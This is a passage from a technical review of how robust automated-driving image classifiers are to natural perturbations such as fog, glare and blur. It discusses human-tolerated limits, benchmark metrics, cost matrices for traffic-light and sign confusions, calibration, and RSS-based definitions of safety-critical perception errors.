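| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
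| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| RGB (colour shift) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The two limits for contrast are far apart. People's accuracy held up to 0.77, but their answers became less consistent from 0.28. Accuracy can hold while consistency falls if new mistakes and new correct answers roughly cancel out.

The limits are valid only for the task and the kind of picture on which the researchers measured them. With the small, blurry images of another collection, CIFAR-10, the limit for JPEG compression was 0.60 instead of 0.94. Hu and colleagues expect engineers to be able to reuse limits for similar pictures, such as road scenes from one area taken with comparable cameras. But engineers shouldn't reuse the car limits for traffic lights, because a colour shift large enough to turn a red lamp green hardly affects whether something is a car.

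### Does ResNet50 withstand noise?

ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, was right about 99.53% of the original photographs and 99.08% of those with Gaussian noise (random speckle) inside the human-tolerated range. The estimated gap is 0.0045, or 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. Hu and colleagues wanted 95% confidence that the true gap was zero or less, so they used a one-sided test:

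0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145

The factor 1.645 cuts off the top 5% of a normal distribution. ResNet50 needed a result of zero or below to pass, and it failed. This means the researchers could not show that it was adequate, but the same data don't prove that noise lowered its accuracy. Subtracting the margin instead of adding it gives −0.0055, so the true gap could also be slightly in the network's favour.

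Putting the burden of proof on the classifier makes sense for a safety requirement, but the limit of exactly zero is a problem because a classifier with the same accuracy on both sets of pictures would pass only about one time in twenty. None of the 13 networks in the study met either requirement with 95% confidence. The researchers attribute this to training data that did not cover the range of changes humans tolerate, but the strictness of the test must also have contributed.

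The researchers judged people more leniently, because they extended the human range until the data showed a significant decline. With more participants, they could have detected smaller declines, and some of the limits would probably have been lower.

The requirement would be more practical if it stated how large a fall is acceptable. If engineers decided in advance to accept a fall of up to 2 percentage points, ResNet50 would pass with its fall of 1.45 points. It would still fail if they allowed only 1 point.

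### What an average can hide

Hu and colleagues illustrate their first requirement, correctness preservation, with three photographs and six brightened versions. ResNet50 correctly classifies one of the three originals and two of the six brightened versions. Its accuracy is 33% on both sets, so it meets this requirement. It fails prediction preservation on the same images, because it keeps its label on all three of the least altered versions but on only five of the six overall.

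The requirement only rules out a decline in accuracy, so a classifier that mislabels two pictures in three could meet it and still be unfit to drive a car. Engineers therefore need to set a separate minimum for accuracy.

A classifier can also meet both requirements and still make dangerous label changes. An invented test has 5,000 red lights and 5,000 green ones. On the clear pictures, the classifier mislabels 100 green lights as red, which would make a car stop needlessly, and makes no other mistakes. In fog, it gets all the green lights right but mislabels 100 red ones as green, which would send the car through a red light. Accuracy is 99% in both conditions. The label has changed on 200 pictures, so the classifier has preserved 98% of its labels. If it also preserves 98% under barely visible changes, it meets the second requirement too.

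The averages also cover the whole human-tolerated range, so good results in thin fog can offset bad ones in thick fog. The amount of thick fog in the test depends on which settings the researchers sample. They sampled uniformly, though they note that heavy snow, for example, matters less for cars in the tropics.

### How benchmarks count label changes

The best-known benchmark for natural perturbations, ImageNet-C, counts errors. *MoireDB* (2025), which presents a collection of artificial training images, explains that researchers alter a standard set of test images in 15 ways, including noise, blur and weather, measure performance on each, and average the results into a "mean corruption error". Each alteration comes in five preset strengths. According to Shen and colleagues, researchers also divide the classifier's error rate by a baseline model's, so a classifier that is wrong on 30% of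 foggy pictures scores 50% if the baseline is wrong on 60%.

Other researchers count changes of label. Shen and colleagues compare the label on each altered picture with the label on the original. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, work with video and define a "flip rate", the share of consecutive observations of the same sign between which the label changes. The three counts can disagree completely, as some invented results for a red light in gradually thickening fog show:

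| Label on clear picture | Labels on five foggier pictures | Errors | Changes from clear picture | Flips between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red, red, green, red, red | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Red | Red, red, green, green, green | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Green | Green, green, green, green, green | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Green | Red, red, red, red, red | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

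Mishra and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in practice when they compared several ways of smoothing labels over time. One version with a flip rate of 1.24% was 62.6% accurate, while another with a flip rate of 2.23% was 65.2% accurate. The steadier version had sometimes assigned a wrong label and kept it.

The choice of measure can also change which classifier looks best. On JPEG-compressed pictures, one network that Hu and colleagues tested ranked second of seven for accuracy on the standard benchmark but last for prediction preservation.

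ImageNet-C's five preset strengths also leave gaps in the scale of visible change. Shen and colleagues divided that scale into 40 steps and found that the benchmark covered only 33% of them for motion blur and 59% for brightness. Almost all of its noisy pictures had a visible change above 0.5, so it barely tests how classifiers cope with light noise.

### Recent results for traffic lights and signs

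For traffic lights, the most direct measurements come from Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*. They trained four detectors on two collections of real street scenes and then added artificial rain, snow, fog, lens flare, wrong exposure or motion blur to the test pictures. None of these alterations changes the signal, so they expected the output to stay the same. (In a separate test they swapped red and green, and expected the output to swap as well.)

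The traffic-light detectors were scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines finding the lights, drawing boxes around them and classifying their state. The weather effects lowered the score by an average of 42.6%, and the camera effects by 41.8%. Fog lowered it the most of the weather effects, by 50.3%, and motion blur lowered it the most overall, by 63.5%. Because the score combines several skills, it doesn't show how often "red" became "green". The detectors' mistakes included missing lights and taking car tail lights for traffic lights.

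Artificial weather can also look unnatural. Graduate students inspected the altered pictures from the larger collection and judged fewer than 10% of those with rain, wrong exposure or motion blur unnatural, but at least 32% of those with snow, fog or lens flare. The detectors' scores fell less once these pictures were removed. However, the students judged only whether a picture looked natural, and nobody measured whether people could still read the lights. Some of the detectors' failures may therefore lie outside the human-tolerated range.

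Road signs have received more attention. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, tested small networks on 14 types of sign, with 3,334 pictures at each of five strengths of snow and of rain. These strengths are labelled "severities" in the dataset, but they refer to the amount of snow or rain, not to harm. In the heaviest rain, a network trained only on clear pictures was right 57.9% of the time. One trained to resist small adversarial perturbations did slightly worse, at 54.0%, so that training did not protect it against heavy rain.

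Training on realistic simulated rain helped. The best result in the heaviest rain, 70.2%, came from a network trained on moderate rain, while the equivalent network trained on the heaviest rain reached 62.8%. The pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels, and again there was no comparison with people.

Real night-time pictures give firmer evidence, because human annotators had to be able to identify the signs. Mishra and Lone (2025) collected 14,044 labelled signs and similar objects on Indian roads for *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*. They tested three recognition systems at night on eight types of sign, with three sets of training data:

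| System | Trained by day | Trained by day and night | Trained at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rishabh et al. | 71.6% | 92.5% | 96.4% |
| YOLO-TS | 71.8% | 93.9% | 96.9% |
| LENS-Net | 83.7% | 89.0% | 93.0% |

The daytime pictures came from a different collection, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the cameras and roads rather than with darkness. But systems trained on suitable pictures read most of these signs, which suggests that the errors of the systems trained on daytime pictures were avoidable.

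Results on selected pictures can still be too optimistic. Mishra and Lone had discarded frames in which glare or blur made it impossible to make out any sign. Mishra and colleagues later returned to the source videos and tested systems on every frame. The accuracy of YOLO-TS, for instance, fell from 89.7% on the selected pictures to 72.9% on the video. The researchers' own system reached 75.3% in dense city traffic at night, 68.6% in rain and 62.1% on unlit country roads. These figures count missed signs as errors, and on the unlit roads finding the sign was the main difficulty. Each condition had only one video, so differences between the roads may explain part of the gap between conditions.

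Distance and motion also reduce accuracy. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), every model was less accurate on signs smaller than 30 by 30 pixels than on the full test set. On these small signs, ResNet50 reached 87.7% and the best model, CLIP, reached 93.1%. In *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), 74% of the evidence for the classifier's answer came from the sign itself in sharp pictures, compared with 58% in pictures with strong motion blur. A classifier may therefore keep the same label under blur partly because of the background, which is little help when the same sign stands somewhere else.

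A complete system does not always perform worse in bad conditions. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that combines camera and lidar and tracks signs over many frames. It missed 0.17% of signs at night and 0.67% by day, and fewer in heavy snow than in clear weather. Road signs reflect headlights strongly, and cars drive more slowly at night, so the system gets more frames of each sign. The human checkers may also have overlooked distant signs in the dark, so the paper treats the night figure as a lower bound. These figures count missed signs, not wrong labels. Night looks much worse for objects that don't reflect headlights. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) found in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* that vehicle and person detectors trained on clear days lost up to 62.9% of their performance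 at night.

### Is a 200-millisecond glance the right standard?

Hu and colleagues limited the viewing time to make the comparison fair, because people given longer can reconsider a picture, while a typical classifier processes it once. That makes sense for comparing two kinds of vision, but a safety requirement has a different aim, and a driver approaching a junction can watch the signal for several seconds. With a longer look, people would recognize some pictures that they can't recognize at a glance, so the measured range is probably too narrow as a standard for driving.

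An automated vehicle also receives many frames, although its other sensors can't detect the colour of a lamp. To set a fair standard for the vehicle, people would watch a short video of the approach and then report the state of the signal. Single pictures would still be fair for a classifier that sees only one frame.

The time at which the answer arrives matters too. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, judge the recognition of stop signs against the distance a car needs to stop. With speed s in kilometres per hour, reaction time r in seconds and road friction f, they calculate this distance in metres as:

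s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

At about 48 km/h, with a reaction time of one second, a car needs 25.8 metres to stop on dry asphalt (friction coefficient f = 0.75) and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). Rain makes a sign harder to read, and the car must also read it from about twice as far away. In tests of five detectors, fog and low sun reduced performance the most, and performance also fell with distance. A limit based only on visible change doesn't account for how far away the sign is.

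Machines can also be more accurate than people on altered images. Shen and colleagues tested 7,718 people and 21 networks on 14 alterations, again with 200-millisecond views but with 16 categories. No network matched people's accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. But under very heavy Gaussian noise, with a visible change above 0.85, the three best networks were more accurate than people. Hu and colleagues describe stability within the human-tolerated range as the minimum to expect from a machine, and the rule works best as a minimum.

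### When "unknown" is the right answer

The rule sets no requirement beyond the human-tolerated range, but an ordinary classifier still returns its highest-scoring label there. *Beyond Scene Priors* (2026) includes an example from a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words. When asked for the colour of a distant traffic light at night, the model answered "Green". This would have been a guess even if it had been right, because the lamp's colour could not be recovered from the data the model had.

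One remedy is to add an "unknown" label. Mishra and Lone did this for signs that annotators could not identify because of blur, glare, distance or an obstruction. The class contains 1,773 examples, about one in eight of the labelled objects. A classifier trained on these examples can learn to recognise unreadable signs.

A classifier that recognises one reason for doubt may miss others. When Mishra and colleagues filmed signs of unfamiliar designs and types, accuracy fell to 37.1%, and the main problem was that the system confidently mislabelled signs it had never learned.

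A confidence threshold is the other remedy, but natural perturbations can make it unreliable. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right. For a network trained with AugMix, a popular method, accuracy in the heaviest rain was 29.7% and the calibration error was 54.6%. If the network was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 84%, and a threshold of 50% would let through many of its wrong answers. Engineers therefore have to check the threshold in bad weather as well as good.

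Adding "unknown" also means that the two requirements must be scored differently. Otherwise, a classifier that always returned "unknown" would satisfy both, since its labels would never change and its accuracy, already zero, could not fall. Inside the human-tolerated range, "unknown" should count as a failure to read the light, because people can read it. Outside the range, a switch from "red" to "unknown" is usually the correct response to a picture that no longer shows the colour, even though it is a label change. A switch from "red" to "green" is wrong inside or outside the range if the light is still red.

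The existing experiments do not show exactly where the switch to "unknown" should come. Hu and colleagues made every participant choose between "car" and "not car", so someone who saw nothing useful had to guess and would often have been right. Offering "can't tell" as a third answer would measure that point directly. For the few networks that classify noisy images better than people do, engineers could compare the labels with the recorded state of the signal, and let a network report a colour beyond the human limit only where it has proved reliable.

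## Which wrong labels are worse than others?

As the invented fog test showed, accuracy and counts of label changes give a needless stop and a missed red light the same weight. A test based on confusion costs instead weights each mistake by how bad it is to report label B when the true label is A.

### The confusion-cost matrix

*Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* describes the usual way to record these costs, a square table called a cost matrix. It has one row for each label the classifier can return and one column for each true label, normally with zeros where the two agree. If every other cell contains a 1, the average cost per picture is the error rate. Ranking classifiers by accuracy therefore means using a cost matrix in which running a red light is as bad as stopping at a green one.

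The costs in this matrix for the traffic light are invented:

| Classifier's label | Light is really red | Light is really green |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 5 (needless stop) |
| Green | 100 (car runs a red light) | 0 |

Now suppose that two classifiers each make 100 errors on 10,000 lights:

| Classifier | Green read as red | Red read as green | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 10 | 90 × 5 + 10 × 100 = 1,450 |
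| Second | 10 | 90 | 10 × 5 + 90 × 100 = 9,050 |

Both classifiers are 99% accurate, but the second has more than six times the total cost. Dividing by 10,000 gives an expected cost per light of 0.145 for the first and 0.905 for the second. The first would have the lower cost whatever the exact numbers, as long as they make labeling a red light green the worse error.

A published error rate may not include enough information for such a calculation. The red-green confusion rate of the colour rule in *AnchorReasoning*, for example, doesn't separate red lights labelled green from green lights labelled red. At a rate of 1%, 10,000 lights would produce 100 confusions, with a total cost anywhere from 500 to 10,000.

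### When should the car proceed?

The same costs can also determine what the car should do at a single light. Let p be the probability that the light is red. Proceeding costs 100 if it is red, so its expected cost is 100p. Stopping costs 5 if the light is green, so its expected cost is 5(1 − p). The car should proceed only if:

100p < 5(1 − p), which means p < 5/105, or about 4.8%

A classifier with only two labels, by contrast, switches from "green" to "red" at 50%. The two thresholds are far apart:

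| Probability of red | Label | Expected cost of proceeding | Expected cost of stopping | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Green | 2 | 4.90 | Proceed |
| 10% | Green | 10 | 4.50 | Stop |
| 49% | Green | 49 | 2.55 | Stop |
| 51% | Red | 51 | 2.45 | Stop |

If glare moves the probability that the light is red from 49% to 51%, the label changes, but the car should stop either way. If glare moves it from 2% to 10%, the label stays "green", but the car should now stop. A tester who counts only label changes would record the first shift, which is harmless, and miss the second.

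In the distant frame of the red-light example, green had the largest share at 31%, but red had 28%. If those shares are accurate probabilities, the expected loss is at least 28 for proceeding and less than 4 for stopping, so the car should prepare to stop even though the label is "green". Red's share was higher, about 36%, in both the glare frame and the half-hidden one, so the same applies to them.

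*Untangling AdaBoost-based Cost-Sensitive Classification. Part I* (2015) notes that multiplying every cost by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the best decision, so the units of cost don't matter. When correct answers have zero cost, the threshold depends only on the ratio between the costs of the two errors, here 20 to 1. At 10 to 1 the threshold would be 9.1%, and at 100 to 1 it would be 1.0%.

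The matrix can also have a row for "unknown". Suppose the car responds to "unknown" by slowing down, with a penalty of 2 whatever the colour. Proceeding then has the lowest expected penalty when the probability of red is below 2%, slowing down between 2% and 60%, and stopping above 60%. "Unknown" is therefore the best label throughout the middle range, including some cases in which red is the most likely colour.

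Averages give little weight to rare disasters, so some engineers want a more cautious measure. *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Kamale and colleagues, 2023) uses conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages the cost of only the worst outcomes, in this case the worst 10%. With the traffic-light costs above and a 2% chance of red, the worst 10% of outcomes after proceeding are the 2% with a cost of 100 and another 8% with no cost, which average 20. The worst 10% after stopping all have a cost of 5, so the car should stop. Under this measure, the car should proceed only if the chance of red is below 0.5%, compared with 4.8% under the ordinary average.

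Liu and colleagues tested their method on pictures of ten types of road sign, with artificial noise and low resolution to imitate a sign seen from a distance. Their software returned the label with the lowest risk instead of the most probable one. This led to the correct action, such as stopping or slowing down, nearly 20% more often than using the most probable label. In poor pictures the software often chose "construction", because the car responds to that sign by driving slowly and carefully. The label was frequently wrong in those cases, but the action was sensible while the sign was still unclear.

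### Are the probabilities still right in bad weather?

The threshold works only if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated. For example, among lights that it gives a 4% chance of being red, about 4% must be red. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) warn in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* that a high softmax probability doesn't always indicate a correct answer.

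A calibrated classifier should become less certain as fog thickens. If the probability it assigns to red rises from 2% to 10%, the car stops, as it should. A classifier is dangerous if it still assigns red a probability of 2% when 10% of such lights are red. The car then proceeds with an expected loss of 10, when stopping would have had an expected loss of 4.5. The output doesn't indicate a problem because the label and the probability haven't changed.

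Natural perturbations can break calibration, as heavy rain did for one of the road-sign networks that Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested. They measured confidence in the top label, but the decision at a traffic light may depend on a small probability given to another label. A classifier could be well calibrated for one and badly calibrated for the other.

Checking the small shares takes a lot of data. Suppose engineers collect 1,000 separate foggy lights to which the classifier gives a 4% chance of red. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, they should expect about 40 to be red, but chance could easily produce anything from 28 to 52, and 52 would be 5.2%, above the 4.8% threshold. Successive frames of one approach wouldn't count as separate lights, because the classifier tends to repeat its mistakes from one frame to the next.

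Liu and colleagues estimated their probabilities differently, using several pictures of the sign taken in a short interval. They fitted a statistical distribution to the classifier's outputs, calculated how often each label would score highest, and treated that frequency as the probability that the label was correct. This works if noise makes the classifier's label vary around the correct one. But if the classifier returns the same wrong label for every picture, the calculated risk of that label is close to zero.

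### Who sets the costs?

Liu and colleagues expressed their costs in thousands of euros. They based the costs on estimates for violations involving each sign, such as fines and vehicle damage, and called the values "user-specific".

Gao and colleagues rated severity in levels instead of money, using failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and rate the consequences. They rated all 43 × 42 = 1,806 possible confusions among the 43 road signs in a German dataset. Level 0 is for harmless confusions, such as reading a pedestrian crossing sign as a school crossing. Level 1 is for confusions that have bad effects but are unlikely to cause an accident. Level 2 is for confusions that can lead to a serious accident, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80. Levels 0, 1 and 2 count for 0, 1 and 10 points.

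The researchers assigned the levels themselves and chose the scores to penalize level 2 heavily. They call the levels "severity", but the levels combine how bad an accident would be with how likely the confusion is to cause one.

The full matrix is in an earlier version of the work, Gao, Wen and Machida's *Safety-Aware Weighted Voting for N-version Traffic Sign Recognition System*. A "no entry" sign read as "go straight" is at level 2, but a stop sign read as "go straight" is at level 0, even though a car that followed the second label could drive into a junction without stopping. The zero may be a mistake, which is easy to make among 1,806 entries, but a classifier that misread every stop sign as "go straight" would lose no points for it.

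Gao and colleagues used the matrix to combine three neural networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, into an "N-version" system, which is one with several independent versions of the same component. They calculated a risk score for each network by multiplying the frequency of each confusion by its points and adding up the results. They then gave each network a weight inversely proportional to its risk. EfficientNetB0 got 0.573, VGG16 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126.

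In "weighted soft voting", the system multiplies each network's shares by its weight, adds up the results for each sign and returns the sign with the highest total. This lets the two weaker networks influence the result. If each network voted for one label with these weights, EfficientNetB0 would always win, because it has more than half of the total weight.

The researchers compared the methods on half of the dataset's test pictures, or 6,315. The safety score is 1/(1 + risk), so a perfect system would score 100%:

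| Method | Accuracy | Level 2 errors | Level 1 errors | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 | 27 | 96.98% |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 | 96.69% |
| Soft voting, equal weights | 98.32% | 14 | 47 | 97.12% |
| Soft voting, weights from ChatGPT | 98.50% | 13 | 42 | 97.35% |
| Soft voting, weights from risk scores | 98.40% | 11 | 24 | 97.92% |

ChatGPT's weights gave the highest accuracy but not the best safety score. The system made about 95 errors with those weights and about 101 with the risk-based weights, but fewer of the 101 were at level 1 or 2.

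Some of the other rankings depend on the scores the researchers chose. Soft voting with equal weights made three fewer level 2 errors than EfficientNetB0 alone but 20 more level 1 errors, so it looks safer only if a level 2 error counts for more than about 6.7 level 1 errors. Gao and colleagues used 10, but using 5 would reverse the order. Engineers who aren't sure what scores to use can calculate this threshold and check whether any plausible score would change their choice.

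The advantage of the risk-based weights is also small. When the researchers split the pictures again at random, soft voting with those weights made 14 level 2 errors, compared with 15 for equal weights and 16 for EfficientNetB0 alone.

The risk-based weights made a bigger difference under attack. The attack searched in ten steps for label-changing alterations of up to 0.03 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The majority vote was then 61.74% accurate and soft voting with the risk-based weights 62.20%, but the majority vote made 338 level 2 errors and the weighted system only 48. Soft voting with equal weights made 66, so the weights account for only a small part of that gap. When all three networks disagreed, the majority system fell back on AlexNet, the weakest of them, which probably explains much of its poor result.

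### What a low cost can hide

In the first test, about 66 of the 101 errors with the risk-based weights were rated level 0, so they had no effect on the safety score. Even if all those ratings are correct, engineers should still know about the errors, because the same confusion could be more severe in a car that responds differently to the sign.

Similarity between signs is a good guide to how often a classifier confuses them, which is a separate question from how harmful the confusion is. In *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving*, Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg ranked the 1,806 possible sign confusions by similarity, measured from a trained network's output scores. The network misclassified 388 of 10,000 test pictures. Of those errors, 284 were in the most similar quarter of pairs and only one was in the least similar quarter. Blur raised the total to 565 errors, with 425 in the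 most similar quarter, and noise raised it to 788, with 564 in that quarter.

Natural perturbations therefore seem to mostly increase confusions that were already likely. Many of these are minor, such as reading one triangular warning sign as another. But speed-limit signs also look alike, and several confusions between them are at level 2 in Gao and colleagues' matrix. A perturbation that adds only a few errors can raise the total severity a lot if it affects those pairs.

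### Grouping labels to avoid setting every cost

Few teams can justify 1,806 separate costs. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) divides the labels into a sensitive and an insensitive group, which reduces the matrix to four costs: one for confusions within each group and one for each direction between them. Its motivating example is tumour classification, where calling a malignant tumour benign can delay treatment, and calling a benign tumour malignant may lead to an unnecessary procedure.

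Even there, how heavily to penalize each error depends on how the label is used. If the label determines which patients a doctor examines again, missing a cancer is clearly the worse error. If it led directly to major surgery, false alarms would be much more serious. *CS-AF* (2020) tested a system for classifying skin lesions on the same images and labels with two opposite penalty matrices. One penalized misclassifying a cancerous lesion much more than misclassifying a benign one, and the other reversed the order.

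In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when stray radiation or electrical interference flips bits in a computer's memory while a network is running. They sorted 11 labels for traffic cameras into three groups: vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, other road users such as cars, and background. They gave a severity of about 1 to mistaking an object for something in a less vulnerable group, and about 0 to any other confusion. They state that this is an assumption, reasoning that the other confusions usually lead to similar or more cautious behaviour.

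The grouping distinguished faults that would look the same in a count of errors. When the flipped bits were in the network's stored parameters, fewer than 41% of the errors were critical, and the most common wrong label was "car", which was usually not critical. Up to 78% were critical when the flipped bits were in temporary results, where the most common wrong label was "background", which was always critical.

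Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, started instead from the German road traffic regulations, listing what a driver must do in response to each kind of object. They grouped objects with the same requirements, which produced 39 legal categories. They then subdivided these by how likely and how harmful a collision would be, judging harm partly from an object's size and rigidity. Finally, they added categories that people find natural, since objects such as trees and walls may be legally equivalent but look very different.

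The categories form a tree, but Mori and colleagues advise against relying on the distance between two categories to measure how serious it is to confuse them. Distance is the same in both directions, while mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than mistaking a dog for a child. They used Germany's official catalogue of traffic penalties to decide where some categories belonged. That gives the tree a public basis, though a fine reflects how seriously lawmakers take an offence, not how much harm follows from it. The tree also leaves out the colour of traffic lights, so it can't be used to rate the error of reading red as green.

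### Is a needless stop a minor error?

These schemes disagree most about errors on the side of caution. Geissler and colleagues assign such errors almost no severity. Under their scheme, a classifier that labelled everything "pedestrian" would carry no risk, although a car that relied on it could hardly drive.

Gao and colleagues assign level 2 both to reading a speed limit of 60 as a stop sign and to the reverse. Liu and colleagues consider it more dangerous to read a 30 mph limit as "stop" than as 15 mph. Mori and colleagues looked for confusions between legal categories that would only make a car more cautious. They found four candidates but rejected the two that involved motorways or built-up areas, because a car that badly misjudges the speed limit can hinder or harm other people.

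The main danger of a needless stop is being hit from behind, which may happen if the label turns from green to red just before the junction and the car brakes hard. Suppose a lorry following closely raises the harm of a needless stop from 5 to 40. The threshold for proceeding then rises from 4.8% to 40/140, or 28.6%, so the car should drive on even with a 10% chance that the light is red.

Few people would accept that result. It suggests that 100 is too low a value for the harm of running a red light, or that the car needs more options than stopping hard and driving on. A car still far from the junction can slow down gently, which does little harm and gives it time to check the light again. In that situation, mistaking red for green is much worse than mistaking green for red. When the car is close to the junction and moving fast, the difference is smaller, and the harm from a needless stop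 depends heavily on the traffic behind.

### The same confusion in different places

A fixed matrix also gives a confusion the same severity everywhere. In the model in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a given probability of perception failure reduced safety more on the open road than at junctions at high speed, but the reverse was true at low speed. Mori and colleagues deliberately left speed out of their categories, while *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates each missed or falsely detected object by the effort needed to avoid a collision.

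Averaging the loss from an error across situations can make it too low for some and too high for others. Suppose running a red light has a loss of 100 at a busy junction and 20 at a quiet one, and a needless stop has a loss of 5 at both. The car should proceed when the probability that the light is red is below 4.8% at the busy junction and below 20% at the quiet one. With an average loss of 60 for running a red light, the threshold is 7.7% at both, so the car would take too many risks at the busy junction and stop too often at the quiet one.

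## When does a wrong label change what the vehicle does?

Engineers can examine each wrong label in the situation where it occurs, rather than assign a fixed penalty to each type of confusion. If the vehicle would have made the same manoeuvre with the correct label, the error did not affect safety on that occasion.

### Safety-critical misses and ghosts

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, formalized this idea in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for how much room a car must keep and what it must do when it has less. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous if the car has less room than the formulas require.

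A safety-critical miss is a dangerous situation that the sensing system reports as safe, so the car doesn't respond. A safety-critical ghost is a safe situation that the system reports as dangerous. A ghost can cause harm if it makes the car brake hard at high speed with another car close behind.

These definitions apply to whole situations, so overlooking an object is not necessarily a safety-critical miss, but a small error can matter a great deal. In one of the researchers' examples, a car travels at 30 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle 150 metres away. If the vehicle is in the car's lane, the car must start braking at 3 m/s² or more. If it is parked at the roadside, 5 metres to the side, the car can carry on. A position error of only about 3% of the distance is enough to confuse the two cases.

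For errors that affect comfort, the researchers use a graded measure. Q(s, a) is a score for taking action a in situation s, and π(s) is the action with the highest score. If the system reports ŝ when the real situation is s, the report is good enough when:

Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) − ε

The chosen action may score at most ε below the best one. Suppose that stopping at a red light scores 10 and driving through it scores −90. Misreading red as yellow loses nothing if the car stops for both, but misreading red as green loses 100 if the car drives through.

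The researchers list a misread traffic-light colour among the errors a sensing system can make. They also note that some errors concern irrelevant objects, such as the signal for a left turn when the car is going straight.

### Should harmless errors count as failures?

Weast (2020) argues in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that errors with no effect on a car's compliance with the safety model "should not be deemed sensing failures". If a system overlooks an object 50 metres off the side of the road, for example, Weast would not count the error, because the safety model would have required the same action if the system had detected the object.

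The same reasoning applies to some label changes. If an object's label keeps changing while the car tracks it, the planner can assume the worst plausible behaviour for any of those labels and leave enough room for it. Switching between those labels then doesn't change what the car does, but the car drives more cautiously.

Weast worked at Intel, which had an interest in the answer because it owned Mobileye at the time. A supplier that reports only the errors that violated the safety model will report a lower failure rate for the same sensor. The fact that an error did not affect safety is not a reason to leave it out of the records.

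Weast also treats false alarms as mainly a matter of comfort, because needless braking does not cause a crash if the drivers behind keep a safe distance. But Weast observes that human drivers often follow too closely. The definition of a safety-critical ghost accounts for this.

### The distance test

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) defines safety-relevant and severe errors in a way that lets engineers count them. An error is safety-relevant if it changes the planner's safety decision, so that the car makes an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or fails to make a necessary one. A safety-relevant error is severe if it can cause a collision in the worst two of four injury classes, which range from no injuries to death.

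Even a safety-relevant error causes a collision only in certain traffic. Overlooking the car ahead has no consequence if that car is pulling away. According to one calculation for a motorway at 130 km/h, a false alarm that makes a car brake hard for one second can cause a severe collision only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 metres away, a gap of about half a second.

To apply the definition to one car following another, Oboril and colleagues use the safe distance from RSS:

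d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time, then brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². The required distance is:

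10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

An error that hides a danger is safety-relevant if the perceived distance is greater than the required distance and the real distance is smaller. The reverse condition identifies needless braking. Some invented errors show how the test works:

| Real distance | Perceived distance | Safety-relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| 35 m | 45 m | Yes: the car should brake but doesn't |
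| 40 m | 41 m | Yes, for the same reason |
| 35 m | Car not detected (treated as infinite) | Yes, for the same reason |
| 35 m | 39 m | No: the car brakes anyway |
| 60 m | 90 m | No: the car doesn't need to brake |
| 45 m | 35 m | Yes: the car brakes without need |

An error of 1 metre counts, while one of 30 metres does not.

In this form the test covers only errors in distance. Suppose the car ahead is stationary but the system reports that it is moving at 20 m/s. The planner then requires 40.4 metres when it should require 65.4, so at a correctly measured distance of 50 metres it fails to brake. A wrong class label can also affect braking indirectly, by changing what the planner assumes about the object. Labelling a car as a lorry changes nothing if the planner makes the same assumptions about both, but if it labels a pedestrian as a post, the planner might not allow for someone stepping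 into the road.

### Hazardous patterns of misperception

A car's actions often depend on a sequence of frames. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines a hazardous misperception pattern as a driving scenario in which a particular action by the car would end in a crash, together with the set of error sequences that would cause that action.

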